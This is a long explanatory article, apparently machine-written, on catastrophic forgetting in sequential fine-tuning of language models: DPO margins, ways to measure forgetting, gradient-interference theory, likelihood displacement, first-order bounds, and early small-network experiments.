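# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential fine-tuning of language models, and how it differs from uniform degradation

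## What forgetting means, and what uniform degradation would look like

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it is trained on something new. Large language models face this problem because developers train them in stages. Suppose a developer first tunes a model to be helpful and then tunes it to be harmless, so that it declines to assist with crimes. After the harmlessness training, the model may be a little worse at every kind of help, or it may have kept most of its helpfulness and lost particular parts. Uniform degradation is the hypothesis that later training weakens everything learned earlier alike, though researchers can mean several things by it.

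The two lessons in this example come from real data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A scoring model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. An example in *Safe RLHF* (2023) shows why. The prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response complies with a well-organised answer and was judged more helpful, while the other refuses, warns of the legal risks and was judged more harmless.

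One network can nevertheless learn both aims. Bai and colleagues found that scoring models trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not. That result applies to mixed training, but developers also train in sequence. The harmlessness training in *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, starts from models that had learned from helpfulness feedback alone. Sequential fine-tuning means training on one dataset or objective and then on another without returning to the first.

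### How training changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because that product is usually tiny, researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.6, or about −1.5 per token. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response.

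A training step takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program then moves each weight (an adjustable number in the network) slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a step on a refusal can change the log-probability of a recipe, and nothing in the harmlessness loss prevents that change. Interference is the effect that a step on one example has on the output for another, and it can help or hurt.

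Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. All later training is post-training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order at the time. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers use these comparisons to fit a separate reward model that scores each response. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Finally, the language model generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is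 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the contrast, RLHF uses the comparisons to build a reward model and DPO uses them to train the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same reward-with-penalty objective and solved it for the reward. The reward of a response then equals a constant times the log of how much likelier the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss that training can lower directly:

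$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\big], \qquad g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to response y is π_θ(y | x), so g_θ is the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and g_ref is the same gap under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger the strength parameter β is, the less the model needs to move away from the reference to reach a given loss. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over the preference pairs.

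Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and training moves them to −39 and −43. The gap between them has gone from −2 to +4, a change of 6, so with β at 0.3 the quantity inside σ is 1.8. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69, its value when the model still equals the reference, to 0.15. The pair also has less effect on the model's weights than before, since DPO scales each pair's gradient by how wrongly the model still orders it. But the loss would be just as low if the two values had moved to −45 and −49, which would make the chosen response less likely than at the start, because DPO rewards the gap rather than the absolute probability of the chosen response.

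That value of 1.8 is the reward margin, which is β times the change in the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The policy margin is the gap under the current model alone ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders and uses both measures, averaging the policy margin per token. The two margins can have opposite signs. If the gap was −10 under the reference model and is −4 now, the reward margin is again 1.8, but the current model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Averaging per token can also change which response scores higher. If a chosen response has 100 tokens with log-probabilities of −1 each and a rejected one has 40 tokens at −1.5 each, their totals are −100 and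 −60. The rejected response is therefore more likely as a whole, although the chosen one's average is higher by 0.5 per token.

The choice of reference model also needs care in a sequence of DPO stages. Bhandari and colleagues train each stage against the model from the start of that stage, but evaluate every stage against the original model. If they used the training reference for evaluation too, every reward margin would be zero at the start of the harmlessness stage, regardless of what the helpfulness stage had achieved.

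Their experiments, like much fine-tuning, use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each addition is low-rank, meaning that it is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, the two matrices in a rank-32 addition have about 262,000 in total. In Bhandari and colleagues' model, LoRA trains about 84 million numbers, equal to about 1% of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. Old behaviour can still change while the original weights are frozen, because the output depends on the frozen and trained parts together. In sequential training, the second stage also continues to update the matrices that hold what the model learned in the first.

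### Forgetting, backward transfer and replay

Forgetting is a fall in performance on something learned earlier, caused by later training. An improvement on earlier material from the same cause is backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave the standard bookkeeping. They test the model on every task after each stage and write R_{i,j} for its accuracy on task j after stage i. With T tasks,

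$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

When a model is fine-tuned for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, the sum has one term, the helpfulness score at the end minus the helpfulness score just after helpfulness training. A negative value is forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "backward transfer" for both gains and losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for gains and counts losses separately, which is clearer.

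The amount of forgetting measured depends on which earlier score the final score is subtracted from. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports one measure that uses the score just after the task was learned and another that uses the best score before the final stage. If a model scores 70 on a task after that task's own stage, rises to 78 because of a related later task, and ends at 72, it has forgotten 6 points by the best-score measure but gained 2 by the other.

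An average score can also hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 12 and gained 12 others. Harmon and colleagues track each question, counting changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as backward transfer. They do this because knowing one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for losing another. Guessing can also produce these changes. If two models guess at random on two-option questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 25% of them, which would count as forgetting, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes that guessing would produce.

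None of these measures can establish that the knowledge is gone, because a model may still store a fact but fail to produce it under the test's prompt. Harmon and colleagues give this warning about their own metric. Researchers call the forgetting spurious when the knowledge remains and can be recovered.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier training data into later training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use stored examples to check each proposed training step rather than training on them directly. If a step would raise the loss on the stored examples from any earlier task, their method replaces it with the nearest step that, to a first approximation, would not. The method still allows the loss on earlier tasks to fall, so later training can improve performance on them, an effect called backward transfer.

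The word "catastrophic" comes from experiments on small networks by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, in which new training destroyed most of the old learning almost at once. Later researchers also use the word for milder losses. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato apply it to any harm that new tasks do to old ones, and a survey table of catastrophic-forgetting literature in Harmon and colleagues includes studies with drops of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Usage is still unsettled in 2026. Bhandari and colleagues call a loss that leaves the old preference above its starting level "partial rather than catastrophic", while others reserve the word for loss that does not reverse.

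### Three versions of uniform degradation

Suppose every old item has a margin, the amount by which the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. For a preference pair this can be the policy margin. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a margin below zero means a wrong one. "Everything gets worse alike" then has at least three readings:

- **Equal subtraction.** Every item loses the same amount of margin.
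- **Equal shrinkage.** Every margin shrinks by the same factor.
- **Equal risk.** Every correct item has the same chance of becoming wrong.

As an example, five old items have margins of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the model gets all of them right. The table subtracts 0.6 from each margin and, separately, halves each margin. It also uses the logistic function from the DPO loss to convert each margin into the probability that the model picks the right answer when it must choose between the two.

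| Margin before | After subtracting 0.6 | Fall in probability | After halving | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 (wrong) | 15 points | 0.1 | 2 points |
| 0.5 | −0.1 (wrong) | 15 points | 0.25 | 6 points |
| 1 | 0.4 | 13 points | 0.5 | 11 points |
| 2 | 1.4 | 8 points | 1 | 15 points |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1 point | 2 | 10 points |

Both rules are uniform, but their effects can look selective depending on the measure. Subtraction flips two answers, so accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would report that training had destroyed the weakly held items and spared the strong ones, although all five lost the same amount of margin. Halving flips no answers but removes more margin in total (3.85 against 3.0), and more than half of that comes from the item with the largest margin. Someone who looked only at margins would report that training had mainly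 damaged the model's most confident answers. Measured by probability, halving affects the item with margin 2 the most.

Under equal risk, if each item has a 40% chance of flipping, two of the five flip on average, as under the subtraction. But the item at 4 is as likely to flip as the item at 0.2, even though it has to lose twenty times as much margin. Equal risk therefore requires training to sometimes damage confident answers far more than doubtful ones, so the damage is uneven on the margin scale. Some items will flip and others won't by chance, so only a pattern that repeats across training runs, or that follows some measured property of the items, is evidence against equal risk.

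"Every preference lost half its strength" is a different hypothesis for the policy margin than for the reward margin, because the two shrink towards different zero points. A policy margin of zero means the model is indifferent between the two answers, so halving it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reward margin of zero means the model behaves like the reference model, which may have been wrong. If the reference had a gap of −2 and training raised it to +1, the reward margin is 3. Halving that margin brings the gap back to −0.5, and the model prefers the wrong answer again.

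Psychologists faced this problem long ago in research on human memory. In *Measuring forgetting*, Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014) compare a group whose recall falls from 80 items out of 100 to 50 with a group whose recall falls from 70 to 40. Both groups lose 30 items, but the second loses a larger share of its starting score (43% against 38%), while the first has the larger percentage rise in errors (150% against 100%). They also recount the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's analogy for equal shrinkage, in which two lumps of radioactive material with the same half-life lose the same proportion of their weight, but the larger lump loses more grams.

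Some findings still hold when the scale changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011), which builds on a 1978 article by Loftus, distinguishes differences that can be removed by a rescaling that keeps larger values larger from those that cannot. If two groups of items both decline and one declines further, some scale will usually make the declines equal, but no scale will do so if one group declines while the other improves. Rescaling also cannot remove the difference if the groups change places, so that the items the model was surer of end up below the others. Either result can refute both subtraction and shrinkage, since both rules lower every positive margin and keep the items in order. Showing only that confident items lost more margin refutes subtraction but not shrinkage, which predicts that result. A claim that forgetting is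 non-uniform therefore has to name the scale or show a difference in direction.

Which scale matters depends on the purpose. Users are affected when an answer flips, but a researcher who wants to know what training did to the network learns more from margins, because they show damage before any answer changes.

### Abilities, examples and time

Forgetting can also be uneven in several ways, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another. It can be uneven across abilities, so that a model loses cultural knowledge, for example, but not mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models after instruction tuning, a form of SFT on instructions and answers. Forgetting was low to moderate overall but higher for culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Forgetting can also be uneven across examples, so that a model loses some items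 within an ability and keeps others. Ten abilities could each lose 5% of their accuracy, which is even across abilities, while the loss within each one fell entirely on rare facts.

Unevenness over training time is the easiest to miss, because most evaluations are run only once, after training ends. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact. They then fine-tuned it only on new people, with no replay. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of A and B declined slowly together. When they overlapped with B alone, recall of B barely changed, but recall of A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned them, though no fact from A had reappeared in training, and then a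 slow, lasting decline followed.

Using a simplified model of memory, Palit and colleagues argue that early fine-tuning moves the internal representations of all old facts in nearly the same way, towards the region of answers that the new facts use. This nearly uniform shift has a highly selective effect on the output, because the answers of B lie in that region and those of A do not. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift shrinks and the model can retrieve A again. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, however, and cause a lasting decline, which is the only part Palit and colleagues call catastrophic. An evaluation at the bottom of the collapse would have recorded A as lost while most of its facts were still stored.

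## Theory: how training on new data changes old answers

When a training step is small, a short formula gives its effect on any old answer. The formula shows why the same step can help one old answer and hurt another, and under what conditions it would hurt them all equally.

### One gradient step

Let f_old be the model's output on an old example. The gradient ∇f_old is a list with one entry per weight, which records how fast the output rises as that weight rises. A step of gradient descent on a new example changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where L_new is the loss on the new example and η is the step size. To a first approximation, the old output changes by the inner product of these two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

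$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla f_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}} = -\eta\,(f_{\text{new}}-y)\,\big(\nabla f_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla f_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The right-hand expression is for the squared loss ½(f_new − y)², where y is the desired output. An old answer changes more when the model's error on the new example is larger, and when both outputs depend on the same weights. If the inner product is zero, the step does not change the old answer, however large the error is.

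In a linear model, the gradient of an output is the input, and the formula is exact. For example, a model with weights (1, 1) adds its two input numbers, so it outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). If the desired output is 0, the error is 1, and one training step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.5, 1).

| Old input | Inner product with (1, 0) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
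| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

One training step halved one old output, left another unchanged and raised the output for (−1, 1). If the correct output there was 1, the increase is backward transfer, and the step did not degrade the old answers uniformly on any scale.

Uniform degradation is still possible, but only under special conditions. If a model adds the same adjustable constant to every output and training lowers only that constant, every output falls by the same amount. Weight decay, a common technique that multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, shrinks every output of a linear model by the same factor. Ordinary training steps on new data do neither unless the old examples are all related to the new data in the same way.

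### The rule for preference pairs

For DPO, the quantity to follow is the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which is the policy margin before averaging per token. Call it m_i for an old pair i and m_j for a new pair j. Let h_j be the new pair's gap minus its gap under the reference model. DPO's loss on the new pair is −log σ(βh_j), and its slope with respect to m_j is −βσ(−βh_j), because the reference gap is a constant. One step on pair j therefore changes the old gap by about

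$$\Delta m_i \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_j)\,\big(\nabla m_i\cdot\nabla m_j\big)$$

The step size η and the strength parameter β scale the effect equally for all old pairs. So does σ(−βh_j), which reflects how much the model still has to learn from the new pair. This factor is 0.5 when the model still equals the reference. With β at 0.3, it falls to 0.14 once training has widened the new pair's gap by 6, and rises to 0.86 if the gap has moved by 6 in the wrong direction. New pairs therefore interfere most before the model has learned them, and interfere less as it does.

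Only the inner product differs from one old pair to another. It equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Learning the new pair strengthens the old preference if the cosine is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative. An old gap that is more sensitive to the weights has a longer gradient, so it moves further at the same angle. Suppose η is 0.001, β is 0.3, and two old pairs have inner products of 200 and −200 with the new one. The first step moves their gaps by +0.03 and −0.03. Once σ(−βh_j) has dropped to 0.14, a step with the same inner products moves each gap by less than 0.01.

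The formula does not include the old pair's margin, so a count of flipped answers combines the effects of the gradients and the starting margins.

The details depend on the optimiser and on which weights are trained. With LoRA, the inner product covers only the small added matrices. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the plain inner product is no longer exact. A step on a batch adds up the effects of all the new pairs in it, and these can cancel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis from SFT to DPO and then to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the training responses change at every iteration. A later section covers whether gradient cosines measured in sequential DPO match the losses.

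### Overlap between tasks

Adding up the effects over a whole training run is easy only if the gradients stay fixed. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, make this assumption. It holds approximately for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, a setting that researchers call the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. A kernel is here a table of inner products between the gradients of examples. After training on a whole new task, the old outputs have changed by

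$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = K_{on}\,(K_{nn}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r$$

K_on holds the inner products between old and new examples, K_nn holds those among the new examples, and r holds the model's errors on the new task before training on it. λ is the strength of weight decay, and I is the identity matrix. Each old example has its own row in K_on, so this theory also gives no reason to expect the answers to old examples to change equally. If r is zero, the model already solves the new task, so training on it causes no learning or forgetting.

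Doan and colleagues use this expression to derive an upper limit on forgetting that grows as the two tasks align, and they conclude that the risk of forgetting is higher when tasks are similar. But they measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the old outputs, so a change towards the right answer counts as much as an equal change away from it.

They tested the theory on small image-recognition problems. One was Rotated MNIST, a sequence of tasks in which the network classifies handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task. Accuracy on the first task had fallen less by the fifteenth task when the overlap between those two tasks was lower. A more direct test used orthogonal gradient descent, which stores gradients from old examples and removes any component along them from each new step. If inner products between gradients cause forgetting, removing them should reduce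 it. Average forgetting fell from 29.6 percentage points to 16.5 on Rotated MNIST, and from 22.7 to 8.3 on a sequence of tasks built from the CIFAR-100 photographs.

The method still left much forgetting because it stores only a sample of the old gradients, and those go out of date as the network changes. Doan and colleagues found that the kernel stopped changing after the first photograph task but kept drifting on the MNIST sequences. Their assumption of fixed gradients therefore failed on the data they had used to test the link between overlap and forgetting.

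### Compatible and conflicting tasks

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, dispute the claim that more similar tasks cause more forgetting. They study linear models with more weights than any one task can determine, and train them to convergence on each task in turn. Training on each task therefore ends at the weights closest to the previous ones that fit the new task perfectly. They assume that a single set of weights can fit every task, so the tasks never conflict.

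For example, suppose the right answer is always the second of two input numbers, and the model starts with weights (0, 0). The old task has one example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 0, which the model already gets right. The new task has one example, an input of length 1 at an angle θ to the old one, with the answer sin θ. Learning the new task moves the model's answer to the old input from 0 to sin θ × cos θ.

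| Angle between inputs | Error on the new task before training | Overlap (cosine) | Damage to the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, because the model still has a fair amount to learn from the new task and that task overlaps substantially with the old one. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting because the model has little left to learn, and nearly unrelated tasks cause little because learning the new one hardly changes the old answers. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the labels, two tasks cause no forgetting exactly when every principal angle between their inputs (a measure of how two sets of directions line up) is 0° or 90°.

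Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the loose upper limit that Doan and colleagues derived. That limit treats the overlap and the remaining error as separate factors, so it does not reflect how the error shrinks as compatible tasks become more alike. But the warning about similar tasks is right when the tasks conflict, a case that Evron and colleagues exclude by assumption. In the linear example at the start of this section, the input (1, 0) was trained towards 0 when its old answer was 1. The overlap is complete, the error is large, and further training would erase the old answer entirely.

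Helpfulness and harmlessness data seem to be partly compatible and partly in conflict. Much of the data must be compatible, because Bai and colleagues' mixed training worked, but the *Safe RLHF* prompt about serial killers is a real conflict. The theory therefore predicts the largest losses on old pairs that conflict with the new data, and small losses or even gains on the rest.

Forgetting can be much worse in longer sequences. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of compatible tasks in which forgetting approaches its theoretical maximum as the number of tasks grows. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences are similar, so each step makes little progress towards the shared solution, while most of the tasks are almost at right angles to the last one. Returning to old tasks prevents this. When two tasks alternate, the worst possible forgetting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the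 number of training stages. The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting also falls, from 45° after one pass to about 18° after five, because alternating between nearly aligned tasks corrects errors slowly. Whether greater similarity means more interference for a given pair of tasks therefore depends on how many times the model has trained on them.

Unlike real networks, linear models cannot form new internal features. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, therefore analysed a two-layer network. A fixed "teacher" network labels random examples, and a "student" network learns to imitate it. The student then learns from another teacher, keeping its first layer but using a separate output layer for the new task. Lee and colleagues assume that the networks have a very large number of inputs and that the student trains on a fresh example at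 every step, so exact equations can predict its error. Simulated networks with 10,000 inputs followed the predictions closely.

Each teacher had one hidden neuron and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks. The student still forgot the first task, especially when the teachers' features were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can use a separate neuron for each of two unrelated teachers but struggles to separate two that are partly alike. When the teachers had identical features, the student's performance on the first task fell quickly after the switch to the second, then largely recovered. This resembles the temporary collapse that Palit and colleagues saw in a language model, though they explain it with a different model of memory, which a later section covers.

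Lee and colleagues also varied the similarity of the teachers' output layers in simulations of wider networks. Peak forgetting was lowest when the teachers had unrelated features but the same output weights, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest when they matched in both. Unlike the student, a language model has no separate output layers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so later training can change the output weights that the old task uses as well as the features beneath them.

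### When DPO makes the chosen response less likely

The first-order rule also explains how DPO can make the chosen response less likely, a possibility that the previous section raised. Let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b the gradient of the rejected one's. A DPO step moves the weights along a − b, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

$$a\cdot(a-b) = \lVert a\rVert^2 - a\cdot b$$

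This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is long enough. For example, if a is (1, 0) and b is (2, 1), the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −1 and that of the rejected response by −3, in units of the step. The gap widens by 2, as DPO requires, but both responses become less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduce it in a simple setting. They gave language models a statement and asked for a one-word reaction. After one pass of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Across all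 models and word pairs, the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point.

"Yes" can gain because of how the model turns its internal state into words. Each word has a vector of weights, and the word scores higher when the internal state points along that vector. DPO pushes the state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that shared part. What remains can point towards unrelated words or opposites, such as "Yes". Razin and colleagues derive this by treating the internal states as if training could adjust them directly, a simplification that ignores how the earlier layers produce them.

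For longer responses, their analysis gives each preference pair a similarity score. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal states, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This has the same form as a·b − ‖a‖², with internal states in place of gradients, so a high score again means that the chosen response's probability is likely to fall. The score also gave useful predictions outside the simplified setting. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs from the training data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

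Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned to refuse before this training began, so the drop is a case of forgetting, even though the new data was meant to reinforce the old behaviour. The drop also shows that margins can miss forgetting, because an old pair can keep its full margin while both of its responses become rare and the model starts producing something else.

Ren and Sutherland described a related mechanism in 2024, which they named the squeezing effect. In the summary given by *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO drains probability from every response except the most confident one. The reason lies in the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Pushing down the log-probability of one word lowers its own score, but it also raises every other word's score in proportion to that word's current probability. The likeliest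 word gains most, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the less likely ones can lose. One step of size 1 against a word with a probability of 1% has this effect:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 89.0% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected word had less than one point to lose, but the second word lost more than six. A strong push against the rejected response can therefore make the chosen response less likely if it was one of the less likely ones. When training can freely set the scores for a single next word, the upward push on the chosen word cancels these side effects. In longer responses, the two pushes act after different preceding words once the responses diverge, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models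 that process images and text, finds the problem when the rejected response is an "easy negative", which the model already ranks well below the chosen one. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected response can remain too large.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, and traces it to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The "No" and "Never" result suggests that they are not quite the same. "No" was already the most likely word, with a probability of 0.85, so squeezing alone would have made it even more likely. Its collapse requires the overlap between word vectors that Razin and colleagues describe.

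### How far the first-order rule reaches

All of this assumes that reasoning about small steps can describe a whole fine-tuning run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this assumption fact by fact on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, they taught a model 320 invented associations and chose 64 of them to protect. They then trained it on 128 new associations for 40 steps, using LoRA and plain gradient descent on small batches. In the others, they protected 64 true facts that the model already knew and trained it on false statements about other subjects. They counted a protected fact as forgotten if its margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest alternative, fell below zero at any check during the run.

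To build their first-order model, they nudged the weights along eight directions taken from the gradients of protected facts, replayed the same training batches, and recorded how far each margin moved at each later check. They then used these response coefficients to predict the effect of new combinations of nudges. At the lowest learning rate, predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 in 15 runs on six models.

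Su and Zhang then used this model to make five predictions about forgetting over whole runs, with success criteria set in advance, and all five failed. Some failed narrowly, such as the predicted probabilities of forgetting, which were off by 0.060 on average against an allowed error of 0.05. Every error was a false alarm. Others failed badly, such as a statistic that had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639 but had a correlation of only 0.075 on new facts. Su and Zhang also found that models with the same margins but different training histories could behave differently later, so the margins alone do not determine what a model will forget next.

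The predictions failed mainly because the weights moved too far. Su and Zhang had checked their model for weight changes of up to 0.08 along the measured directions, and at 0.08 its relative error was already 37%. Forgetting a typical fact in the smallest model took a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as far. The random order of the training batches alone moved the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run left the region where the predictions had worked.

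The first-order rule can fail badly over such a distance, even in a model with just two weights whose output is their product. Suppose both weights start at 1. If each falls by 0.08, the rule predicts that the output will fall by 0.16, close to the true reduction of 0.154. If each falls by 1.4, the rule gives an output of −1.8, which would flip the answer, but the true output is (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16, so the answer stays the same. The prediction fails because each weight's effect depends on the other weight, which has also changed. Better measurements near the starting point would not solve this in general. Su and Zhang prove that two smooth systems can agree completely inside any checked region and still differ by any amount in their probability of a later event outside it.

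What local measurements can sometimes provide is an upper limit on the risk for a particular fact. For this Su and Zhang use a standard inequality about sums of random steps:

$$P(\text{forgotten}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,\big(V+c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right)$$

Here a is the smallest distance between the fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during one reference run. V estimates how much the random batch order spreads the margins, with a safety factor of 2, and c is the largest change that one step's randomness can cause. R measures how much the response coefficients change during the run, converted into units of margin. With a = 0.7, R = 0.2, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the limit is about 1.2%. If R is at least as large as a, the formula gives no limit.

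That restriction was essential. A simplified version that Su and Zhang tried, with R set to zero, put the risk below 5% for 81% of the facts they considered. But in 14 of 112 experimental conditions, some of those facts were forgotten significantly more often than the limit allowed. All 34 of these facts had an R at least as large as their distance to the boundary, and their margins varied across repeated runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. The complete version covered only 24% of facts, but it held in every condition, with no forgetting in 34,256 combinations of a covered fact and a test run.

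The evidence has limits. The mathematical guarantee applies to the first-order model, so the success on real language models is an empirical observation. Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing part of the data, and the 43 conditions they ran to confirm it contained only three violations of the simplified limit. A large R also poorly predicts that a fact will be lost, since most facts with R above a survived every run. The experiments used supervised training on facts rather than DPO on preferences. Under Adam, the measured responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

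Even so, the results count against the version of uniform degradation in which every fact is equally at risk. None of the 1,436 facts with R below a was forgotten in any test run, but 63% of facts with R at least 16 times a were forgotten at least once. Part of that contrast comes from comparing gentle training runs with harsher ones. But in five of the six conditions that Su and Zhang examined separately, the distance to the boundary ranked facts by risk better than their simplified limit did. This result cannot rule out the version in which training subtracts the same amount from every fact's margin, because that would also put facts with small margins at greater risk.

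## Experiments on small networks: which training examples are forgotten

Researchers first measured catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks that memorised sums and lists of items. Later they used image classifiers, which let them track each training example separately. Many ideas about forgetting in language models came from these experiments, but most of the networks were far smaller than language models and did much simpler tasks. Some experiments follow a network through a single training run in which every example repeats. Others change the data partway through, as sequential fine-tuning does, and the old examples never return.

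### Sums and memorised lists

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the old sums right.

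McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic to distinguish it from ordinary human forgetting. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn a new adjective for each syllable. People forgot the old pairs fairly gradually, whereas the network McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task forgot its old pairs abruptly.

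Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input, on items they had studied one after another. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items. Further learning did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

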